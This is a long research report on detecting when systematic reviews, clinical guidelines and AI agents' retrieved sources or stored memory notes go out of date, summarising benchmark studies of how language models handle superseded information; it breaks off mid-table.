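Overall, 83% of the matches were good and only one was poor. "Still valid" was right for 83 of 85 conclusions. But for 16 of the 27 conclusions graded "possibly out of date", the update made no substantive change, which counted as a fair match. The method was therefore better at confirming that a conclusion still held than at identifying the ones that would change. The test covered only nine reviews, and the researchers were judging their own team's predictions.

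The method's two clearest mistakes came from a review of treatments for acid reflux. The review had concluded that surgery and medicine worked about equally well. The team graded this conclusion "still valid," but the update found that surgery relieved symptoms better. One of the studies behind this change came out after the team's search. The team also advised deleting a conclusion about three endoscopic procedures because it believed they had left the market, but one was still in use and another later returned. Keeping the conclusion and marking it as needing an update would have been better.

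AHRQ then combined the two methods for regular checks. Between June 2011 and November 2012, Ahmadzai and colleagues checked 24 reviews and rated two as a high priority for updating, five as medium and 17 as low. The age of the search was an unreliable guide to priority. One high-priority review had a search 29 months old, while some low-priority reviews had searches up to 33 months old. *Surveillance system assessing the need for updating systematic reviews*, a shorter account by the same team, reports that only one of ten reviews had changed priority when rechecked after six months. The team concluded that yearly checks would be enough. It also found nine relevant safety alerts from regulators, one of which affected a review's priority.

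### A checklist for the whole decision

The Ottawa and RAND methods mostly address whether new evidence would change a conclusion. In 2014 Cochrane brought together a panel of review authors, editors, statisticians and guideline developers to consider the wider question of whether an update is worth doing. The checklist that Garner and colleagues published in 2016 has three steps:

1. Check that the question still matters to somebody and that the original review used sound methods.
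2. Look for new studies, new information about old studies, and better methods of analysis.
3. Judge whether any of these would change the review's findings or its credibility enough to justify the work.

A review can fail the first step even though its answer is correct. A 2001 Cochrane review compared two rehydration solutions for children with diarrhoea, and the World Health Organization then recommended the better one worldwide. The review no longer needs updating because the decision it informed has been made. An agent that sees only the date might think this review had been neglected, so the panel proposed standard terms for reporting a review's update status and the reasons for it.

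The third step includes credibility because readers may reject a review that leaves out a well-known study. A Cochrane review on treating children for worms added a trial of two million children for this reason, although the trial didn't change its conclusions. If a journal retracts a study included in a review, the panel advises authors to find out why, remove fabricated data from the analysis, and consider whether to remove the same researcher's other studies too.

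The panel concluded that "mechanical rules appear unworkable" and that each review needs to be judged individually. That fits the RAND grades, whose milder warnings were wrong more often than right.

### Revising one recommendation at a time

Guideline groups can apply the same cycle to single recommendations. The Australian Living Evidence Consortium's *Living Guidelines Handbook* (2022) treats each recommendation as a separate unit for updating, so one guideline can contain both living and static recommendations. The consortium's working standard is to search for evidence every three months and to consider and publish updated recommendations every six months. Groups can search more often for a fast-moving topic, as NICE did with weekly searches on COVID-19. They can also seek approval for one changed recommendation instead of resubmitting the entire guideline.

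Revising piece by piece makes it harder for readers to know which version they have. To address this for reviews, Akl, Khabsa and colleagues (2024) set reporting standards in *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*. They ask authors to number each version, describe what changed since the previous one, and state the search schedule and any plan for ending the updates. Between versions, a status note should state whether the review is still living and whether the team has found new studies. Readers need both facts, because a team that has stopped searching may miss new studies that exist.

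### When living reviews stop

Teams can't update a review forever. Murad, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Proposed triggers for retiring a living systematic review*, suggest ending the updates in any of four situations:

- The evidence has become conclusive for the outcomes that matter to the decision, as judged by GRADE certainty as well as statistics.
- Patients, clinicians, policymakers and researchers no longer need an answer to the question.
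- Nobody expects new studies.
- The team has run out of resources.

Murad and colleagues applied these triggers to their own living review of drugs given after surgery for high-risk kidney cancer, then published a final update and retired it. Their first three triggers largely reverse Cochrane's conditions for starting a living review, but the fourth is different because a team can run out of money while important trials are still under way. Readers therefore need to know whether a review was retired because its question was settled or because the team had to abandon it.

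According to *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, *The BMJ* gives a living review two years, after which the editors and authors should assess whether to continue it.

Many teams stop updating their living reviews without announcing it. *The life and death of living systematic reviews* (2023) examined 76 living reviews found in a search up to April 2021. Nineteen had a planned update interval and had been updated at least once. For eight of those 19, more than three times the planned interval had passed since the last version. None of the 76 carried a retirement notice in its latest version.

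The updates that did appear were close to schedule, with a median interval 1.12 times the planned one, so a reader who looked only at published versions would have thought the system was working well. The lapses show up only when the time since the latest version is included, for the same reason that a survival study has to include censored documents. The group of 19 is small, and almost two thirds of the 76 reviews concerned COVID-19, so the lapse rate may differ for other subjects.

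Many living reviews also didn't show that they needed to be living. *Compliance with existing standards* (Golob, Leinberger-Jabari and colleagues, 2026) assessed all 23 Cochrane living reviews available in June 2022 and a random 23 of the 113 from elsewhere. Ten of the Cochrane reviews clearly met all three of Cochrane's conditions for starting a living review, and six followed all of its guidance on methods. None of the non-Cochrane reviews clearly met all three conditions, and none followed all of the guidance. Clinical guidelines had cited only ten of the 46 reviews, which is surprisingly few given that living reviews should address questions that are priorities for decisions.

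The team then ran a narrower search for living reviews published between January 2025 and 9 January 2026, and included ten. Four of the five Cochrane reviews met the conditions and three followed the guidance. Of the other five, one met the conditions and one followed the guidance. Those proportions are better, but the groups are too small to establish a trend. Golob and colleagues also judged each review by what its authors explicitly reported, so some reviews may have met a condition that went unreported.

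One proposed explanation is that review authors don't know Cochrane's standards exist. That may change, since Cochrane announced on 10 November 2026 that its Handbook, the main manual for review authors, now has its first chapter on living reviews.

### Can AI do the updating?

Automation could make living reviews easier to sustain, because much of the work is repetitive. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* tested otto-SR, a system that uses language models to screen articles, extract data and assess each study's risk of bias. On 32,357 citations from five reviews, otto-SR identified 96.7% of the relevant articles, compared with 81.7% for graduate-level researchers. Both excluded about 98% of the irrelevant ones. The system also extracted data more accurately than the researchers, at 93.1% compared with 79.7%.

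The researchers then used otto-SR to repeat and update the main analyses of the 12 reviews in one Cochrane issue. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the originals. Some of the extra 50 were presumably published after the original reviews, so the difference doesn't show how many studies the originals missed. With the added studies, the results became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one. Under the Ottawa method, a change in significance would normally count as a signal that a review needs updating, but it doesn't show that doctors should change what they do.

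Two human reviewers examined every discrepancy and verified the screening and extraction results used in the new analyses. A 2026 conference abstract with the same title reports that the work took two days and equates it with about 12 years of human work. *Why can't epidemiology be automated (yet)?* points out that this comparison assumes one year per review. It is also unclear whether the two days include the human checks.

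Most tests of such systems are hard to evaluate. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, examined 229 studies that had tested language models on 440 review tasks. For 99.8% of the tasks, the original researchers didn't report locking the test set before they refined their prompts. If they adjusted the prompts after seeing the test results, the scores would be too high. Some may have locked the test set without saying so, but readers can't tell. For 64.8% of the tasks, the researchers claimed that the model outperformed a comparator, and for 47.5% they claimed that it was ready for practical use, almost always with qualifications.

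*Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a scoping review from October 2026, reports that language models can write search queries but can't yet search or screen reliably enough on their own. This appears to conflict with otto-SR's screening results. The review bases its finding on an earlier evaluation, and models have improved quickly since, so the finding may be out of date. For now, the best-supported approach is the one the otto-SR researchers used, in which a model does most of the work and people check anything that would change a conclusion.

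### What an agent can copy

An agent that maintains a store of guidelines could follow much of the same routine, checking each source on a schedule and also whenever a large trial reports, a regulator issues a safety alert or a guideline body publishes a replacement. If the clinic's agent had checked its beta-blocker advice only every July, it would have missed the two trials of August 2025 for eleven months, but a trigger would have prompted a check within days. The trigger should only start a check, though, because most of the safety alerts in AHRQ's programme did not change a review's priority.

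The agent should then revise only the claim that the evidence affects. In the beta-blocker case, that is the advice for patients with an ejection fraction of 50% or above. If the agent marked the entire guideline as out of date, it would lose advice that still holds. While the evidence is unclear, the agent could mark a claim "possibly out of date", as the RAND team did, and leave the wording unchanged.

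Every check should leave a dated note, even when nothing has changed. Otherwise the next agent or person to use the advice can't tell whether somebody confirmed it last week or nobody has looked at it since 2019. The note should also distinguish "checked, nothing new" from "new evidence waiting" and "no longer monitored".

The agent can apply the same test to sources that other people maintain. If a living review is scheduled for an update every three months but its last version is a year old, the agent should look for a more recent status note. If it finds none, it should treat the review as an ordinary one that is only as current as its last search.

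## Do AI models notice when a retrieved source is out of date?

These checks only help if the agent's model acts on the results. In most tests, models used outdated sources in much the same way as current ones, even when the date was visible. Large models did far better once they were told when the old advice had stopped applying.

### How one old document overturns a correct answer

Ahmed and colleagues ran the most direct test. They collected 317 documented reversals: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. For each reversal, they wrote a question with its current and superseded answers, and prepared two short documents from dated official sources, one supporting each answer.

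They first asked a model every question with no document and set aside the ones it got wrong. They then asked the rest again with the outdated document added. The poisoning rate is the share of these answers that went wrong:

*P* = (right without a document but wrong with the outdated one) ÷ (right without a document)

If a model gets 50 questions right on its own, but gets 15 of those wrong after reading the outdated documents, *P* is 30%. Mistakes the model would have made anyway don't count.

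The most detailed comparison tested two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on medical questions. The models received a one-line document containing a year and the old recommendation. Without instructions on how to use it, Llama had a poisoning rate of 30% and Qwen had a rate of 37%. When the researchers told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. In each model, the instruction made 19 more answers wrong and corrected none.

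The higher rates partly measure how well the models followed the researchers' instruction, so the lower rates are a fairer measure of whether a model notices an outdated source by itself. But the instruction is realistic. Developers often tell a model to rely on the retrieved text so that it doesn't make things up, though this makes matters worse when the text is out of date.

When six open models received the up-to-date medical documents with the same instruction to follow them, the documents corrected 97–100% of the models' wrong answers and made none of their right answers wrong. Turning retrieval off would prevent poisoning but also lose these corrections.

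Larger models were no safer. When they were told to follow the document, medical poisoning reached 85% in Qwen2.5-72B and 91% in Llama-3.1-70B. The newest model in the study, an April 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, answered at least 92% of the questions correctly in every subject without a document. One outdated document then overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. It did better in law (12 of 46 overturned), software (2 of 18) and platform policy (2 of 15), though these samples are small. Medicine may be harder because old medical advice often still applies to some patients, unlike an overruled precedent or a withdrawn command.

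Models may also follow a document that they have labelled as doubtful. In a separate test, Ahmed and colleagues asked the two small models whether each medical recommendation was current, superseded or uncertain. Qwen labelled 76 of the 87 outdated recommendations uncertain and only one superseded. Llama labelled all 87 superseded, but it gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Llama could answer 53 questions unaided where it had labelled the document superseded, but it still got 35 of them wrong when given the document. Qwen could answer 49 unaided where it had labelled the document uncertain, and it got 36 of those wrong. Software could withhold every document that a model labels superseded or uncertain, but with Llama this would also remove almost half of the current ones.

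These rates may differ from the error rates of working agents. The documents were one-line statements, without the surrounding text of a real guideline or the history that an agent's own stored notes might contain. Most of the detailed tests used open models from 2024. An automatic judge classified the short written answers and agreed with the final human labels on 92.5% of a sample of 200. The two people who labelled that sample had at first agreed on only 76%, so some answers were hard to classify. The benchmark also gives each question one current and one superseded answer, which doesn't fit a case like the beta-blocker, where the old advice still holds for some patients.

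### A date is not a validity period

A model might do better if it knew when the old advice ended. To test this, Ahmed and colleagues chose 50 reversals for which official sources clearly identify when the earlier recommendation stopped applying. They showed each model the same old document twice and changed only the date of the question. The document was valid on the first date and out of date on the second, so the right answer changed.

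In one version of the test, the models saw only the dates. In two others, the researchers also stated when the old advice stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table. They scored each model by taking its share of old answers on the earlier date and subtracting its share on the later date. A score of 100 points means the model always switched correctly, and 0 means the date made no overall difference.

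| Model | Dates only | End of validity in a sentence | End of validity in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

With dates alone, the two large models switched for only 6 and 7 of the 50 items. When the end of validity was stated, Qwen switched for all 50 and Llama for 47 or 50, depending on the format.

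This is probably because the second task is much easier. A model given only dates has to recall that the rule changed and roughly when, whereas a model given the end date only has to compare it with the date of the question. Ahmed and colleagues found some evidence for this inside the large models. When they copied the internal activity linked to the question's date from one version of the prompt into the other, the preferred answer largely changed to match. Some of the components involved in this effect also helped the models compare ordinary dates and numbers.

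A label like "applied until March 2024, when version 3 replaced it" is therefore much more useful to an agent than "published in 2015". Someone still has to find out when the source stopped applying, and the test left out cases like the old beta-blocker advice, which has no single end date. The small models also improved far less than the large ones, so a developer who uses a small model should have ordinary software compare the dates.

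### Why a model's memory is a poor check

A model could reject an outdated document if it had learned the newer advice in training, but models tend to know recent advice least well.

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight models on 512 questions from Cochrane reviews whose verdict had changed. For example, a 2011 review found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, and a 2019 update concluded that they may help a little. The models answered from memory with "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and gave the outdated verdict 32–41% of the time.

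Random guessing among the three possible verdicts would pick the outdated one a third of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the models preferred the old answers. It does show that they had little reliable knowledge of these questions.

On a larger set of 16,501 questions, Vladika and colleagues found that average scores for every year after 2016 were lower than for any earlier year. They also searched the public training text of one model, OLMo 2, and found that older Cochrane reviews appeared in it more often than newer ones. Older reviews have had longer to spread across the web, so their conclusions appear more often in training data.

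Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, found a similar pattern in medical guidelines. Their TempoMed-Bench benchmark has 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that changed between editions. The options include the current advice, the old advice, two wrong answers and "I don't know". OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time and the old advice 15% of the time. Across models, accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the end of training. A model may therefore be inaccurate even about a guideline published well before its training ended.

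Models were worse still at remembering which advice applied when. When Guan and colleagues asked what an earlier edition had recommended, accuracy was only about a quarter to a half of what it was for the current edition. In another test, they took pairs of old and new statements and asked whether the guideline in force in each year from 2000 to 2026 supported each statement. GPT-5 switched from the old statement to the new one at the right time in only about 4% of cases, and in 78% its answers followed no consistent pattern. This helps to explain why dates alone made so little difference in the test by Ahmed and colleagues.

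### Ranking by date and filtering by validity

Another option is to keep old documents from reaching the model. Ahmed and colleagues built a search system that held one current and two outdated documents for each question. It took the four closest matches and re-ranked them with a fixed formula:

score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text mentions replacing earlier advice

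Recency runs from 0 for the oldest document in the collection to 1 for the newest. Suppose an old guideline has a similarity of 0.80 and a recency of 0.40, while its replacement has 0.78 and 0.95. Similarity alone would rank the old guideline first. The formula ranks the replacement first, with a score of about 0.87 against 0.60.

The researchers tested this re-ranking with Qwen2.5-7B and OpenAI's GPT-4o on the medical and legal questions. With correct dates, it reduced the share of poisoned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, from 61–70% to 53–61%, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. More than half of the answers were still poisoned. When the dates were missing, the changes ranged from a 4-point fall to a 1-point rise, and none was significant.

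When the dates were wrong, the re-ranker did worse than plain similarity search, which sometimes selected the current document. The re-ranker never did, in any subject. In the example above, swapping the two recency values would put the old guideline well ahead. A cataloguing error or a forged date could have this effect.

Even when documents are dated correctly, the newest one is not always the one that applies. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) contains 312 questions about German statutes, and for 197 of them the right answer depends on an older version of the law. In one, a police officer in March 2017 orders a blood test for a suspected drunk driver without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful at the time, but an amendment that took effect on 24 August 2017 would have made it lawful, so an agent that always preferred the newest text would answer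 incorrectly.

Prior and colleagues built a system that reads the date of the events from the question and keeps only the provisions in force at that time. It then searches what is left. They compared it with models that could search the open web:

| Questions | Model | Right outcome with web search | Right outcome with validity filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law changed after training ended | ChatGPT-5.1 | 47% | 83% |
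| Law changed after training ended | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 63% | 83–87% |
| Older version of one provision applies | ChatGPT-5.2 | 47% | 73% |
| Older version of one provision applies | Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 79–81% |

Part of the advantage probably comes from searching a clean collection of statutes instead of the web, but Prior and colleagues report that accuracy also fell substantially when they removed the date filter. The filter requires the dates when each version was in force. A statute book can record these for every provision, but few medical document stores could record them for every recommendation.

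### Recognising a change without applying all of it

A model that finds the right version may still misapply it. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces ChronoEvo, a benchmark built from 1,709 changes to guideline recommendations. The researchers gave 14 models the old recommendation, its year and the relevant evidence from the newer guideline, and asked for an updated recommendation.

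GPT-5 then judged whether each response recognised the direction or meaning of the change, whether it was clinically correct, and whether it included every clinically important part of the revision.

| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Applied it in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
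| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna are OpenAI models from mid-2026, and Sol had the best results of the 14 models. The researchers told Sol which advice was old and gave it the evidence for the new advice, but about one in twelve of its responses was still clinically wrong.

Only a minority of the failed responses repeated the old recommendation. Zeng and colleagues analysed Qwen3-4B in most detail, and only 5.9% of its responses kept outdated advice. More often, a response left out a condition, stated the wrong strength of recommendation or described the wrong group of patients. In the beta-blocker case, a response saying "these drugs are no longer routine after a heart attack" would reflect the change but omit the ejection fraction.

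An incomplete answer isn't always harmful. Two surgeons checked 300 responses and judged that 144 did not apply the revision in full. Of these, 61 were clinically wrong, while the other 83 left something out but still agreed with the new guidance. The sample deliberately included extra examples of some types of revision, so these proportions may not hold for the whole benchmark.

Telling the model to prioritize newer evidence helped a little. In Qwen3-4B, the share of responses that kept outdated advice fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. The share that applied the revision in full hardly changed. It would be better to compare the response with the new recommendation one condition at a time, including the patient group, dose, threshold and strength.

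This study has some risk of circularity, because GPT-5 extracted the revisions, verified them and judged the responses. When Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge for Qwen3-4B instead, the gap between recognition and full application barely changed, from 32 points to 31. The surgeons also found a large gap. They were somewhat stricter than GPT-5 about what counted as full application, so the automatic scores may be slightly too high.

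### Does searching for newer evidence help?

Search can help a model find current advice, but the benefit varies a lot. Vladika and colleagues added the abstract of the first result from PubMed, the main database of medical papers, to each of their 512 questions. This raised five models' scores by 3 to 16 points out of 100, but all the scores remained low.

Guan and colleagues tried two more capable research tools, ToolUniverse and Biomni, with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The change in accuracy, in percentage points, was:

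| Model and tool | Questions about current guidelines | Questions about earlier guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | −1.2 | +3.6 |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | +1.1 | +2.2 |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | +5.6 | +14.1 |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | −3.2 | +5.9 |

The tools helped most with earlier guidelines, which the models recalled least accurately. In one failure Guan and colleagues describe, the agent found the right guideline but answered wrongly after a general web search added other documents. They think the conflicting sources caused the error. That is plausible, but one case can't show how often this happens.

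A test with newer models was more encouraging. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) used 225 facts that had changed since the models' training, such as a footballer's club, a company's revenue or a warning on a drug label. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in its family, judged whether claims were accurate. It was right 56% of the time without search and 97.5% with OpenAI's own web search, excluding cases where it declined to answer.

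The remaining errors often came from reading too little. In 54% of its searches, Luna opened no pages and relied on the short extracts in the search results. In August 2026, Walters and colleagues asked it whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It searched once, opened no pages and answered yes, citing PayPal's website, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March.

Walters and colleagues gave Luna and six open-model set-ups the same fixed search results. Answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model opened no page, and 1.3% when it opened and cited one. Harder questions might account for some of that difference, so the researchers also ran a direct comparison on 50 claims about athletes who had changed clubs. One open model, Gemma 4 31B, accepted the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the right page itself, and never when the page was already in its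 prompt. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, still accepted 8 of 49 outdated claims with the page in its prompt.

Opening the page is especially important for drug information. The search extracts contained the current fact for 91% of questions about whether a person had died, but for only 8% of questions about drug labels. Developers can require an agent to open and cite the source before it acts. This rule is easy to enforce because the software can track which pages the agent opened.

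### Using a second model as a checker

Developers can also have a second model check the sources behind an answer before the agent acts on it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with 48 internet technical standards that later standards had replaced. The researchers gave the checker an answer that cited the old standard, along with the title, date and abstract of both standards. They removed any sentence saying that the new standard replaced the old one.

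GPT-5.5 caught 46 of the 48 outdated citations from these texts alone, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 43, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 37 and the open model Gemma 4 26B caught 31. The checkers also considered the date of the question. When the question predated the replacement, the old standard was still the right one to cite, and three of the checkers raised no false alarms about validity while Claude raised three.

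These checkers did much better than the models Ahmed and colleagues tested with dates alone, possibly because the checkers were given the old document alongside its replacement rather than on its own. An agent that finds an old guideline should therefore look for its replacement and give the model both.

Comparing documents can fail when a newer standard amends an older one but leaves it in force. The checkers wrongly reported a replacement in 6 to 9 of 48 such cases, always when the two titles were nearly identical. They seem to have treated a close resemblance as a sign of replacement.

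Shah and colleagues also gave the checkers a record of which standards had been replaced. With a correct record, the checkers caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, but a simple lookup without AI would have caught them all. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 of the old standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 outdated citations each checker caught.

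| Checker | Both texts, no record | Texts and incomplete record | Texts, incomplete record and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The incomplete record made every checker worse, even though the checkers could still read both texts. Changing "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" made little difference. When warned that the record might omit replacements, three of the checkers regained most of the catches they had lost, but false alarms about amended standards also returned. If an agent's records are incomplete, its developer should say so next to each entry, because a checker may otherwise treat the lack of a recorded replacement as proof that the old document still applies.

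## What goes wrong when an agent relies on its own stored notes?

Organizations that publish guidelines usually announce when they replace one. Nobody tells an agent when its own notes go out of date, so it has to work out which ones no longer apply.

Developers give agents memory so that the agents can use facts from one session in another. After a conversation or task, the software saves short notes, such as "takes metoprolol" or "cycles to work", and later retrieves the ones that match a new request. *LEDGER* (2026) compares several designs. In MemGPT, the model edits its own memory. Mem0 extracts facts after every session, and the model uses each one to add, change or remove a note. Zep also records when each fact was true. In all three, a language model decides when a new fact replaces an old one.

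If the model misses the change, the store keeps both the old note and the new one. Suppose the clinic's agent saved "takes metoprolol" in January and "stopped metoprolol" in June. A search for the patient's medicines would match both. After a few years, the store might hold four or five versions of the same fact, each correct when the agent wrote it.

### Changes that nobody states outright

People often mention a change without saying what it replaces. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 scenarios of this kind. In one, a user who cycles to work every day asks about gear, and months later mentions a broken leg. The researchers hid the two conversations among unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They then tested each model in three ways:

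- **Noticing the change.** Does the user still cycle to work?
- **Rejecting an outdated premise.** The request is for a bike maintenance plan, "since" the user rides every day.
- **Acting on the new state.** The user asks for a commuting plan for the week and mentions neither the bike nor the leg.

In half of the scenarios, the new remark is about the same fact as the old one, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities in a Portland apartment. In the other half, it is about a different fact that undermines the old one, as in the broken leg example. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest overall among the models tested, at 55.2%.

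| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same fact changed | Related fact changed |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the change | 92% | 69% |
| Rejected the outdated premise | 30% | 14% |
| Acted on the new state | 71% | 55% |

Gemini had the whole history in its prompt, so a failed search can't explain these errors. The second row matters most for an agent, because people rarely ask whether its notes are current. They assume they are and give instructions such as "renew her metoprolol as usual".

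Adding memory software didn't reliably help. GPT-4o-mini scored 8.7% on its own and between 5.1% and 17.8% with five existing memory systems. The best of them, LightMem, retrieved the matching old note for 60.5% of new facts, but marked only 3.3% of those notes as needing an update. Chao and colleagues' own prototype, CUPMem, checks old notes when new evidence arrives and marks each one as still valid, replaced, out of date or uncertain. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score to 68.0%, but the model still acted on the new state in only 32% of one kind of scenario and 43% of the other.

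Some of the expected answers are debatable. In one scenario, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat, and the expected conclusion is that the user has moved. The user could also be on holiday, so a careful agent might ask. A broken leg only suspends a user's cycling, and the old note should apply again once the leg heals.

Later systems have scored above 55.2%. In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 scored 39.5% across all 400 scenarios when it was given retrieved extracts instead of the full history. Adding a check of each draft answer raised this to 73.6%. The check lists the facts about the user that have changed and tests whether the draft fits each current value. Checking only what the draft states would miss many errors, because a commuting plan, for example, can depend on an outdated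 fact without mentioning it. When GPT-5.5 checked only what drafts stated, it found the outdated premise in 38% of the open-ended tasks.

Even when nothing had changed, the extra check rewrote 80% of answers, mostly by adding a question for the user. A restricted version rewrote 3% and still scored 72.3%. The restricted version is probably the better choice for an agent that handles routine requests all day.

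*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used only the harder half of the scenarios, where a related fact changes. It recast each one so that an agent leaves a team and returns after the others have changed the plan. With Gemini 3 Flash, the paper's system scored 89%, compared with 70% for the best of the simpler methods. The scores depend heavily on the model, since the same system reached only 52% with a Qwen model. They also aren't comparable with the 55.2%.

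The harder part of updating stored notes is tracing which other notes depend on the changed fact. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can correct a fact and still carry out a plan based on the old one.

### The right note first, with the old one beside it

Even when someone states a change plainly, the agent still has to retrieve the right version. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as a cyclist's team or a company's owner, and reported results for 468 of them. For example, the store might contain a note that Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe and a later one that he plays for TotalEnergies. A question about Sagan's current team matches both notes about equally well. Ordinary similarity search ranked an old version first for 53% of the questions.

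Sorting notes by date can help. Murshed took the two closest matches and put the newer one first, which raised the share of questions with the current note on top from 46% to 93%. For facts with three or more versions, the share was only 53%, because the current note was often not among the two closest matches.

Murshed then gave the top five notes to two models and asked them to answer. For comparison, two further set-ups put the same note first for any given question, but one kept the old versions and the other removed them.

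| Notes given to the model | Current note first | Qwen2.5-14B correct | GLM-4.6 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity search | 46% | 56% | 61% |
| Similarity search, then sorted by date | 93% | 33% | 68% |
| Better search, old versions kept | 99% | 33% | 68% |
| Better search, old versions removed | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Sorting by date made Qwen's answers much worse, even though it usually put the current note at the top. GLM improved a little. Murshed doesn't know why the two models differ, but when the same notes appeared in reverse order, sorting by date helped Qwen. A developer who measured only whether the top result was current would have missed the decline in Qwen's answers.

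The notes behind the results in this table had no dates. When each note included its year, both models answered at least 94% of the questions correctly in all four set-ups. Dates made little difference in the tests by Ahmed and colleagues, where a model was given one old document and had to recall that it had been replaced. Here both versions were in the prompt, so the model only had to pick the later one.

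Telling a model which notes are newer doesn't always stop it from using an old one. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered notes and told them that higher numbers were newer. When one note held the current fact and the other three were unrelated, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated note with the old version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every new error repeated the old fact.

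The test may exaggerate the problem, because many of the "new" facts were false. In one case, the old note had the correct author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, Pierre Beaumarchais, and the "new" fact replaced him with Thomas Kyd. The models may therefore have preferred what they had learned in training.

### Recognising that two notes describe the same fact

Removing old versions works only if the software correctly identifies which notes describe the same fact. If it fails to connect "takes metoprolol" with "came off the beta-blocker in June", both notes stay. It may also delete a correct note if it wrongly connects notes about two patients with the same surname.

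In Murshed's main test this was easy, because every note gave the person's or organisation's full name. Murshed then shortened the names in later notes, so that "Marcelo Ebrard" became "Ebrard" or "M. Ebrard". The table shows how often the current note came first under each matching method.

| How the software matched notes | Full names | Short names |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name from a list | 97% | 17% |
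| GLM-4.6 decides | 85% | 46% |
| Similar wording | 86% | 51% |
| Approximate spelling, using a list of names | 97% | 71% |
| List of names and their short forms | 97% | 78% |
| Perfect matching | 98% | 83% |

Even perfect matching reached only 83% with short names, because the similarity search sometimes failed to find the remaining note. When the software also matched the name in the question against its list, a step that needs no language model, approximate spelling rose from 71% to 83% and the list with short forms from 78% to 91%.

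GLM-4.6 did poorly mainly because it left too many notes about the same fact unconnected. The comparison is a little unfair because GLM-4.6 had no list of names. A clinic has lists of its patients and of medicines with their brand names, and its agent should use them instead of asking a model to judge from the wording alone.

Existing products don't always remove old versions of a fact, even when they have a feature for it. Murshed tested three of them on 150 facts. An earlier release of Mem0 updated old notes as new ones arrived, but a later release only added notes, and turned 329 statements into 857 notes without updating any. Graphiti, the open-source engine behind Zep, correctly marked most replaced facts as invalid, but its default search didn't use those marks. The search put the current fact first for 35% of questions, which rose to 83% when Murshed ranked valid facts above invalid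 ones. This was a small test with one main model, but a developer can run a similar check in minutes by storing two versions of a fact and asking for the current one.

### When an outdated note looks newer

An agent may also have both an old note and a current value from a live source, such as a calendar. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested how four small Qwen3 models choose between the two. The models have 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). In one of the 150 tasks, the calendar lists a meeting in Room B, but an outdated note lists it in Room A.

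The researchers simulated the tools by pasting the calendar's answer into the prompt as text, and the models couldn't call the calendar again. The study therefore measures how models weigh two pieces of text, which is only part of what a working agent does.

Without the note, every model chose correctly at least 98% of the time. The three larger models also ignored a plain outdated note, while the smallest followed it in 19% of cases. Hu and Ramachandran then varied four features of the note:

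- whether it had a label identifying it as a note;
- whether its date was older or newer than that of the current value;
- whether its source was plain or official-sounding;
- whether it came first or last in the prompt.

Each of the four features had two settings, so every task had 16 versions. To measure the effect of one feature, the researchers averaged how often a model followed the outdated note in the eight versions with that feature and subtracted the average for the other eight. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

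| Change to the outdated note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
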